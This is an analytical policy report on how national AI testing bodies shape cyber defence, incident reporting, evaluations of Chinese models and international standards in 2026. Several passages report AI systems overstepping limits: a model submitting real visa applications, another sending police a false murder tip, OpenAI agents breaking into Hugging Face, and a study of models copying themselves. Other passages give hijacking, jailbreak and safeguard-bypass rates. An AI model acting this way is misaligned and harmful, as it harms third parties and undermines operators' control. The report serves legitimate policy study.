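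The June 2026 executive order is best known for its early-access scheme, but it also tells agencies to strengthen the country's defences. The cyber-defence agency CISA must issue binding directives that speed up the protection of civilian federal systems. It must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, these tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Other agencies have to look for grant money and expand hiring of security specialists, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

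The order also created a clearing house for software flaws, which Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) says was due by 2 July. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. Its work has four steps, which The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes in part:

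1. Companies and researchers send in reports of flaws through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University.
2. Software and analysts remove duplicates and check that the flaws are real.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first.
4. The clearing house alerts the people who maintain or use the software and coordinates the patches.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It also depends on companies being willing to report their own weaknesses. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a lawyer's warning that a bank's report could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. Latham & Watkins found nothing in the order to prevent the government from using a report against the company that sent it.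 A 2015 law protects some sharing of this kind, but when Gold Eagle launched, the law was due to expire in September. An official told The Record that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

Security experts disagreed about whether the clearing house was needed. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said the private sector was already doing the job well. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on disclosing flaws, saw value in checking reports and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, the Treasury lacked the necessary relationships, and a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Money and better protection could answer her objections, which are mostly about how the government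 is running Gold Eagle, but they would not answer Stamos's.

The clause that set up the clearing house gives CAISI no role. If its evaluators find that a new model is good at attacking a certain kind of software, they can tell Gold Eagle, but the order does not require anyone to ask them.

### The demand for incident reports

Some dangers become known only when a developer discloses them. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. In July, another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia's police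 a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

In response, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which called reporting "not optional" but named no penalty and cited no law, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. It is therefore closer to a demand than a mandate, though companies that remember June's restrictions on Anthropic may treat it as binding.

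Within about a week, the task force had asked Emil Michael, a senior War Department official, to design a reporting process, and NIST, the NSA and CISA had published voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, breaching the limits its operator set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent. The guidance also covers near misses, and asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and find the cause of an incident before restarting a system.

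Such reports would help testing bodies design evaluations around things that models have done. But plaintiffs and prosecutors could also use an honest report to learn what the company knew and when. In November the task force was urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to the software vendor Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would probably bring in more reports but weaken companies' incentive to prevent incidents.

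EU law already requires companies to report serious AI incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas Californian officials said the break-in fell below their state's reporting threshold. However, Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU law may not cover future incidents. GovAI adds that the law does not require an independent investigation, so it did not ensure that anyone outside OpenAI would establish what had gone wrong.

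### A head start for defenders

Defenders can do more with a warning if they also have the model that prompted it, because they can use it to look for the same weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, and large banks were among the first users. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes this as a success and a better approach than a state clearing house. The June order is meant to give its trusted partners a similar head start.

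The benefit to everyone else depends on who gets the model early.

| Early user | What it repairs | Who else benefits | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of widely used software | Its product | Every customer that installs the update, at home or abroad | Customers that update slowly |
| Bank, hospital or utility | Its own systems | Its customers or patients | Similar organisations with the same weakness |
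| Security firm | Its clients' systems | Clients in any country | Organisations that cannot afford its services |

Institutes should usually tell software makers about their findings first, because a hospital in Manila can install the makers' updates on the same day as one in Boston. But attackers can study an update to find the weakness it fixes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Outsiders that install updates slowly may therefore be in more danger than before.

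Suppose two power companies each need 45 days to find and repair their worst flaws, and the first gets the model 30 days before release. If criminals can misuse the model from release day, the first company is exposed for 15 days and the second for 45. If the model's safeguards hold until a comparable open-weight model appears four to seven months later, both companies finish in time. A head start therefore matters most when safeguards are weak, and it helps little if a hospital needs a year to replace old equipment.

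The June order's examples of organisations to help are all American, but foreign defenders can still find plenty of flaws with models already on sale. In the British trial, many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code when people gave them well-designed tasks. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* recommends that defenders use AI to check their own code. Foreign defenders may still miss the flaws that only the newest model can find.

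### Where the chain breaks

Findings can arrive too late. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release in November, and the public warning followed on 1 December. Philadelphia's police waited more than two months to learn where their false tip had come from.

The people who understand a warning often cannot make anyone act on it. Ofcom can press the operators it regulates, but an ordinary British manufacturer could ignore the ministers' letter. In October Narayan said that the country's cyber defences were "likely" to be breached (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). By then the government was planning changes to the law and a new system for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

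CISA, the agency that should act, may also be too weak. The June order relies on it to get security tools to hospitals and utilities, but Stamos says the administration had already hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) found in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was also missing from the new task force.

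Even a strong agency can receive more reports than it can handle. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* describes how AI tools are flooding the global database of software flaws and lowering the quality of its data. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week but receives 80. After ten weeks it has a backlog of 300, and a new report waits six weeks. If a filter removes half the incoming reports as duplicates or mistakes, only 40 a week remain and the backlog starts to shrink. Gold Eagle could therefore help by filtering reports, even if it found no flaws itself.

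After a flaw has been checked, somebody still has to write, test and install the patch. In August CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. This is sensible, but it means knowingly leaving some flaws unpatched, and the owners of minor systems may never hear that their systems are affected.

### From safety at home to standing abroad

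Kendall and Jarvis called AISI "the most advanced capability of any government in the world" for understanding frontier AI. Foreign officials can easily dismiss such praise, but they can try the British code-scanning exercise themselves for a few thousand pounds in model usage. If it finds serious flaws in their own systems, they have a reason to take AISI's next warning seriously. Britain can also earn goodwill when a developer repairs safeguards that British testers found to be flawed, because companies sell the same models in many countries and the repair benefits users in Denmark too.

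A government can protect its own country first without losing much goodwill if the head start is short and it warns its allies before attackers can use the weakness. Allies are likely to resent the head start if they learn of the danger from the press, or if it lasts longer than the repairs and gives domestic companies a commercial advantage. For example, Washington's wish to test American models before its allies do is harder to defend as protection if American banks can use those models while foreign hospitals wait.

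The usual argument for limiting who sees test results is the risk of leaks. If each of 50 domestic partners independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Adding ten allied cyber agencies with the same chance raises it to about 45%. The added risk is real, but most of the total comes from the domestic partners, and the ten agencies could pass on warnings to thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities.

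## Testing a rival country's models

A country's companies and criminals use some models built in a rival state, and those models' developers are unlikely to give the country's testers early access. If the weights are public, though, the testers can download the model without asking and attack it in private.

A test in July 2026 showed how much it matters whether testers can download a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July but planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. NIST said they had run only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

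A government can use tests of a rival's models to warn its own users, to measure the rival's progress, or to persuade other countries not to buy the models. Each use needs a slightly different test. A warning should cover the version that people actually use, with whatever safeguards it has. To measure progress, testers need to find out the most the model can do. A foreign buyer wants a comparison with the alternatives, at local prices and in the local language. Much of the argument about CAISI's reports arises because CAISI tries to serve all three purposes with them.

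### What the American centre found

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Its main reports up to July 2026 were:

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Ability tests | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 13 of 19 benchmarks | Best American model ahead on almost all |
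| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind in hacking and software |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 | Similar to a model released 6 months earlier |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 | Unnamed | 2, both on hacking | Well behind the best American models |

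The first and harshest report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

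In December CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi's scores were better than that description implies. It solved 50.5% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, against 36.7% for V3.1, and tied with V3.1 at 40% on the other. It also scored about 7 percentage points higher on each of the two mathematics tests.

By May 2026 the finding on cost had changed. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it cost between 53% less and 41% more. The range is so wide partly because developers charge different prices for new input, for input the model has already processed ("cached") and for output:

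| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the task. A task that uses 200,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output costs 42 cents with DeepSeek and 24 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But a long task in which the model rereads its own work, using for example 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of cached input and 50,000 of output, costs 38 cents with DeepSeek and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

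### Rates behind the ratios

The most quoted finding about DeepSeek is that agents built on its most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their data, which evaluators call hijacking. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the agents were hijacked, since it would be 12 whether the rates were 12% and 1% or 96% and 8%. A careful company might tolerate an agent that is hijacked 12% of the time, but not one that is hijacked 96% of the time.

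Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that attempts to steal two-factor login codes succeeded 37% of the time with DeepSeek's model and 4% with the American one. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives 48% and 0% for sending phishing emails. The American model is much safer, but an attacker who tries repeatedly could still succeed. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get a login code from the American model 34% of the time and from DeepSeek's 99% of the time.

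CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The results on security had become more mixed by July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model, though American closed models resisted attacks tailored to them for longer. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten practical tasks that involved building an attack. A company that avoided Chinese agents because of the 2025 finding on hijacking would need to reconsider that decision.

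NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, but its announcement gave no rates. The December report found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded the set of questions by then, so the two reports' scores are not comparable. The difference between languages is good evidence of censorship because it comes from a single model and doesn't depend on which American model CAISI chose. The low rates in Spanish and Arabic also make the political warning weaker for a buyer in Mexico or Egypt.

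### Were the comparisons fair?

The choice of American models can change the result. CAISI's December table includes gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which is the natural alternative for a company that wants to run a model on its own computers. DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks in the table but higher than gpt-oss on six. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on seven, though gpt-oss is much smaller than either Chinese model. CAISI published all these scores, but its summary stressed the gap to the leading closed models.

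Cost comparisons depend even more on which models are compared. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model with similar public benchmark scores and a similar price per token. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5, which had similar ability on short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a government could cite the first to show that DeepSeek is slightly cheaper or the second to show that it is about 45 times cheaper.

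The joint report on Kimi K3 made such checks impossible. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the report did not name the American models, which averaged 76.2% on a test of building cyberattacks, compared with Kimi's 32.2%. The pause on public reports about American models may explain the omission, but readers cannot tell whether the comparison was with models on general sale.

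Critics can also object that CAISI tests downloaded models without the provider's protections. A developer that sells access to a model usually adds filters around it, and CAISI did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It replies that a company running the model itself gets no such filters unless it adds them, so the tests match that use. This is a good answer for a bank that runs the model on its own servers, but a weaker one for someone using DeepSeek's app.

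In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to measure ability and switched them on to measure safeguards. Each choice makes sense separately, but together they show the American models at their most capable in one chart and their safest in another, a combination that an ordinary customer cannot buy. The filters probably make little difference to mathematics scores but could make a large difference to hacking scores, so a report meant for buyers should include ability scores with the filters on.

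CAISI took care to run the Chinese models properly. It reproduced the developers' scores on some public tests to rule out faults in its set-up. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop tests that DeepSeek won.

### The minister's version

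When CAISI published the first report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim fits the results on hacking and security but fits those on general knowledge poorly. On one broad exam, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, since CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company and none from France, Canada or any other foreign country.

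Lutnick's words don't make the measurements wrong, but they appeared in the same announcement, so a foreign official could not easily tell which claims came from the tests. CAISI's later reports contain less of this language. They also include findings that Lutnick is unlikely to have chosen, such as DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. AISI's part in the Kimi K3 test also added credibility, because AISI has no instruction to promote American products.

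Findings that a government would not welcome are less reassuring when they support its policy anyway. In 2025 Lutnick cited the weakness of Chinese models as a reason to avoid them. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited their strength, based on CAISI's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Both worries can be reasonable, since a model may be risky for its users and useful to criminals. But a sceptic in Brasília may well ask what test result would have led the US government to call a Chinese model acceptable.

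### How far behind are they?

A gap in months is easier to understand than a benchmark score. To calculate it, AISI finds an older closed model that performs about as well as the new open-weight one and counts the months between their releases. It measured performance on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and separately on its cyber ranges.

CAISI's method is more elaborate and comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

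*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

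The results for the same model vary widely:

| Open-weight model | Who tested it, and on what | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, on benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, cyber range | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
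| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Familiar public tests make the gap between rival countries' models look small. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, six points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers may have trained on the public questions, and the best models already get close to full marks on them.

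The gap looks bigger on long tasks. On AISI's cyber range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than results from short tasks, because it has fewer ranges. The headline estimate of four to seven months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because DeepSeek did worse on the cyber range than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

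The most useful result in the table is that two institutes, using different hacking tests and methods, both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6.

Both methods show when closed models had the ability that open models have now, which is different from how long open models will need to match today's best. UK AISI cautioned in its analysis that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

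NIST says Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Anthropic found that the model could build complete attacks on its own and, according to the House committee, considers it comparable to Mythos Preview in this ability. That would put Z.ai about four months behind Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in alarming people about models without safeguards, so its view needs checking.

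Because GLM-5.3's weights were public, others could check at least part of what was claimed about it. Irregular, a private testing firm, found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Japan's institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither result proves that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, but both support the claim of a large improvement.

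*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The House committee says someone with the weights can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

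### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers can download American open-weight models too. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that it had told two models to make working copies of themselves on the computer they were running on. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine.

This work does well on openness by the standards applied to CAISI. The team named both models and reported their success rates, and anyone can download the models and repeat the test. The results also made the Chinese model look more dangerous than the American one, so they are unlikely to be propaganda. But ten trials are too few to rank the two, because a gap at least this large would appear about 14% of the time even if they were equally good at copying themselves. The models also had tools, an explicit instruction to copy themselves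 and no defences to overcome. The paper's title announced that AI had passed a "red line", which, like Lutnick's statement, claimed more than the evidence could support.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader study of American and Chinese models, covering dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and manipulation. The study sorted models into green, yellow and red zones and put none in the red. The laboratory chose the thresholds for these zones, so a foreign government would have to accept them as well as the scores to rely on the results.

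Chinese testers have a harder job because the best American models are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China and are unlikely to give a Chinese institute a version without filters. A researcher with an account abroad can test the public version, but the company can see the questions. The US government can therefore learn more about China's best open-weight models than Chinese testers can about America's best. This advantage would shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, and the House committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

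### Did the reports change what anyone bought?

CAISI could not have prompted the best-known foreign restrictions on DeepSeek, which came about eight months before its first report. Italy blocked the app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use within weeks. These governments were mainly concerned about privacy and where users' data went, which testing a downloaded model cannot settle.

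In the United States, the report gave people who already wanted restrictions another argument for them. Axios reported that a congressman hoped it would help a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. By late July 2026, wider restrictions on Chinese models were still a possibility, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). The commentary argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage without stopping anyone else from using the models, and noted that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argued that neither a ban nor ignoring the risks would serve American interests.

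American companies kept using the models. More than a year after the first warning, the House committee found Chinese open-weight models "already widely used across the American economy", often in ways that are hard to track. Its investigators had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committee's explanation suggests that CAISI's reports had little effect, although companies might have used the models even more without them. According to the committee, the models attract buyers because they are cheap, free to adapt and close to the best in performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price. CAISI had told buyers in its first report that DeepSeek lacked two of these advantages, price and performance.

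A warning about DeepSeek is also of limited use to a foreign buyer, such as a hospital in Nairobi, that cannot afford the American model in the comparison or has to keep patients' data on its own servers. Governments may also respond more to events than to test scores. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If South Korea now restricts such models, it will be hard to show that CAISI had much influence on the decision.

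## Shaping international standards and other countries' methods

While a warning about a Chinese model may change one company's purchase, a standard can affect how thousands of companies build, test and buy AI for years, including some that have never read a testing body's reports.

### How a practice becomes a rule

Standards often start as a piece of software or one team's way of running a test. Other teams copy it, and someone writes it down as advice. That advice may then become a formal standard, a law or a large buyer's purchasing requirement.

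| Stage | Example | Who decides the content | How a user can get out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tool | Inspect, AISI's test software | The people who maintain the code | Switch tools or change the code |
| Copied method | Japan's use of American guidance on AI risk | Each country that copies it | Stop using it |
| Guideline | The Network's 2026 guide to automated tests | The institutes that draft it | Ignore it |
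| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI | National standards bodies, by vote | Do without the certificate |
| Law or purchasing condition | The EU's AI Act | Legislators, or the buyer | Leave the market or lose the contract |

Early movers probably gain most when the first guideline is written. Only a few teams have a working method by then, so one of them usually supplies the draft and the others amend it. Before that stage, users can easily switch to a better method. Afterwards, many more people have a say and the work slows down. An international standard typically takes about three years, enough time for nine generations of frontier models at the rate of three a year given by Lionel Tarassenko.

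A guideline has little force until a law or a big customer relies on it, but a law can rely on it without repeating its contents. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they build national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their safety plans. Advice from AISI or NIST could therefore gain influence in California without the state voting on it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

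Safety policies have already moved most of the way from advice to law. In such a policy, a developer states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle as usual and how it would respond. Anthropic published one in September 2023. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recorded that Britain had asked other leading developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit. Sixteen companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies.

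By the end of 2025, the EU, California and New York had all adopted rules that require such plans. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that all three sets of rules cover models a developer is still using only in-house. This matters because Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Britain deserves some credit for turning safety policies from one company's practice into something governments expected of the whole industry. It did so mainly through summits, and AISI's tests contributed little.

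### Inspect: many users, limited control

AISI released Inspect in May 2024. A tester gives the software a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks, logs in detail what the model did, and scores the results so testers can compare models from different companies. A companion collection provides more than 200 ready-made tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own software because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, the American non-profit, built its testing platform on top of Inspect. AISI says that other government institutions use Inspect, but does not name them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that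 "several" other national institutes use it.

METR's move from its own testing tool, Vivaria, to Britain's Inspect is the best evidence that Britain has changed another organisation's methods. METR switched because Inspect was good. It has nothing to sell in Britain, and no British law applies to its work.

But anyone can use Inspect without following AISI's advice, and can copy and change the code without permission. Testers also make the important decisions themselves, such as which dangers to look for and how bad a result has to be before a minister should worry, so two institutes could use Inspect on the same model and give their governments opposite advice.

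AISI's influence is probably greatest over users with little time or expertise. A new institute is likely to begin with the ready-made tests because they need no setup, and it will know less about any danger those tests leave out. Outside organisations also have some influence on AISI. METR contributes to the code of Inspect, whose creator, JJ Allaire, founded a separate organisation, Meridian Labs, so some of the expertise in the British government's own tool lies outside government.

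In 2026 AISI published the Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of its testing system. It covers how to isolate a dangerous model, control and record the use of companies' models, give researchers a place to work, and run the largest open-weight models. AISI suggests that organisations can use it for "building their own AISI", and presented it to other members of the Network in Seoul in July. A country that builds its laboratory to this plan should find British methods easier to run than anyone else's, which should help Britain when the Network drafts its next guideline. No published guideline yet shows this happening.

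### The American framework and the export package

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before the United States announced a testing body. It is voluntary advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides the work into four functions:

- govern: decide who is responsible for the risks
- map: work out how people will use the system and whom it could harm
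- measure: test and track those risks
- manage: choose which risks to deal with first, and act

*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) says that countries such as Japan modelled their own AI guidelines on the framework. NIST and its Japanese counterpart later published tables matching the terms in the two countries' guidance. Singapore did the same for its own testing scheme. A company that follows one set of guidance can use the tables to see how much of the other it has covered.

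The framework spread easily partly because it requires little. Companies are expected to measure risks, but the framework does not prescribe a particular test or passing score. Japan could therefore adopt its structure without accepting an American judgement about any model.

American influence lasts longer when a law refers to NIST's framework instead of copying it. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI. NIST can therefore change what Texan companies do without a vote in Texas. Foreign governments have reason to be more careful, because in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A country that had promised to follow the latest version would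 have had to accept this change, which it could have avoided by copying the 2023 text.

That same month, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, which the government can support with loans and diplomacy. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the package as running "from chips to models to standards".

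Standards can spread this way without anyone being persuaded that they are good. Suppose a health ministry buys an American package for its hospitals. Its engineers learn the American security settings and record-keeping, and the next supplier has to offer something compatible. The ministry may then write those requirements into its tenders, since switching systems would be expensive. This influence comes from market strength, and the American testing centre adds to it only if buyers want its tests.

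The centre could help the exporters if it resumed reporting on American models and published careful reports on those in the package. For now, a ministry in Jakarta can read the US government's findings on China's GLM-5.2 but has no equivalent report on the American model it is being offered.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Under it, developers should assess severe risks, test for them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

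Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Those that sign can show they comply by following the code, while those that refuse have to show it some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The code is meant to serve until Europe has formal standards, which take much longer to write.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

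A signature is weak evidence of influence, because several of these companies already had safety policies. According to METR, Meta also has one, though it refused to sign. A company's actions after an accident are stronger evidence, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in.

The code can also affect people outside Europe. A developer can write a separate copyright notice for European customers, but it is very unlikely to train a separate frontier model for them. If it tests the model more thoroughly to satisfy EU regulators, customers in Kenya get the better-tested model too.

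The EU has less control over timing. Suppose a new model would earn $4 billion in its first year, spread evenly, with a fifth from Europe. Delaying the European launch by three months would cost $200 million, while delaying the launch everywhere would cost $1 billion. A company that expects a slow review in Brussels will usually launch elsewhere first. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld some Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

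### Britain's bid to write global standards

Britain lacks the EU's market and America's AI companies, but it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree on one set of principles and standards, to give governments the "transparency and access" they need to prepare for risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) says the leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027.

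The pledge's mention of "access" is notable because AISI has no legal right to see a model. Two days after the speech, news broke that the White House had asked for models to be withheld from AISI. An international standard that expected developers to give qualified testers access would help AISI in a way that a purely British law could not.

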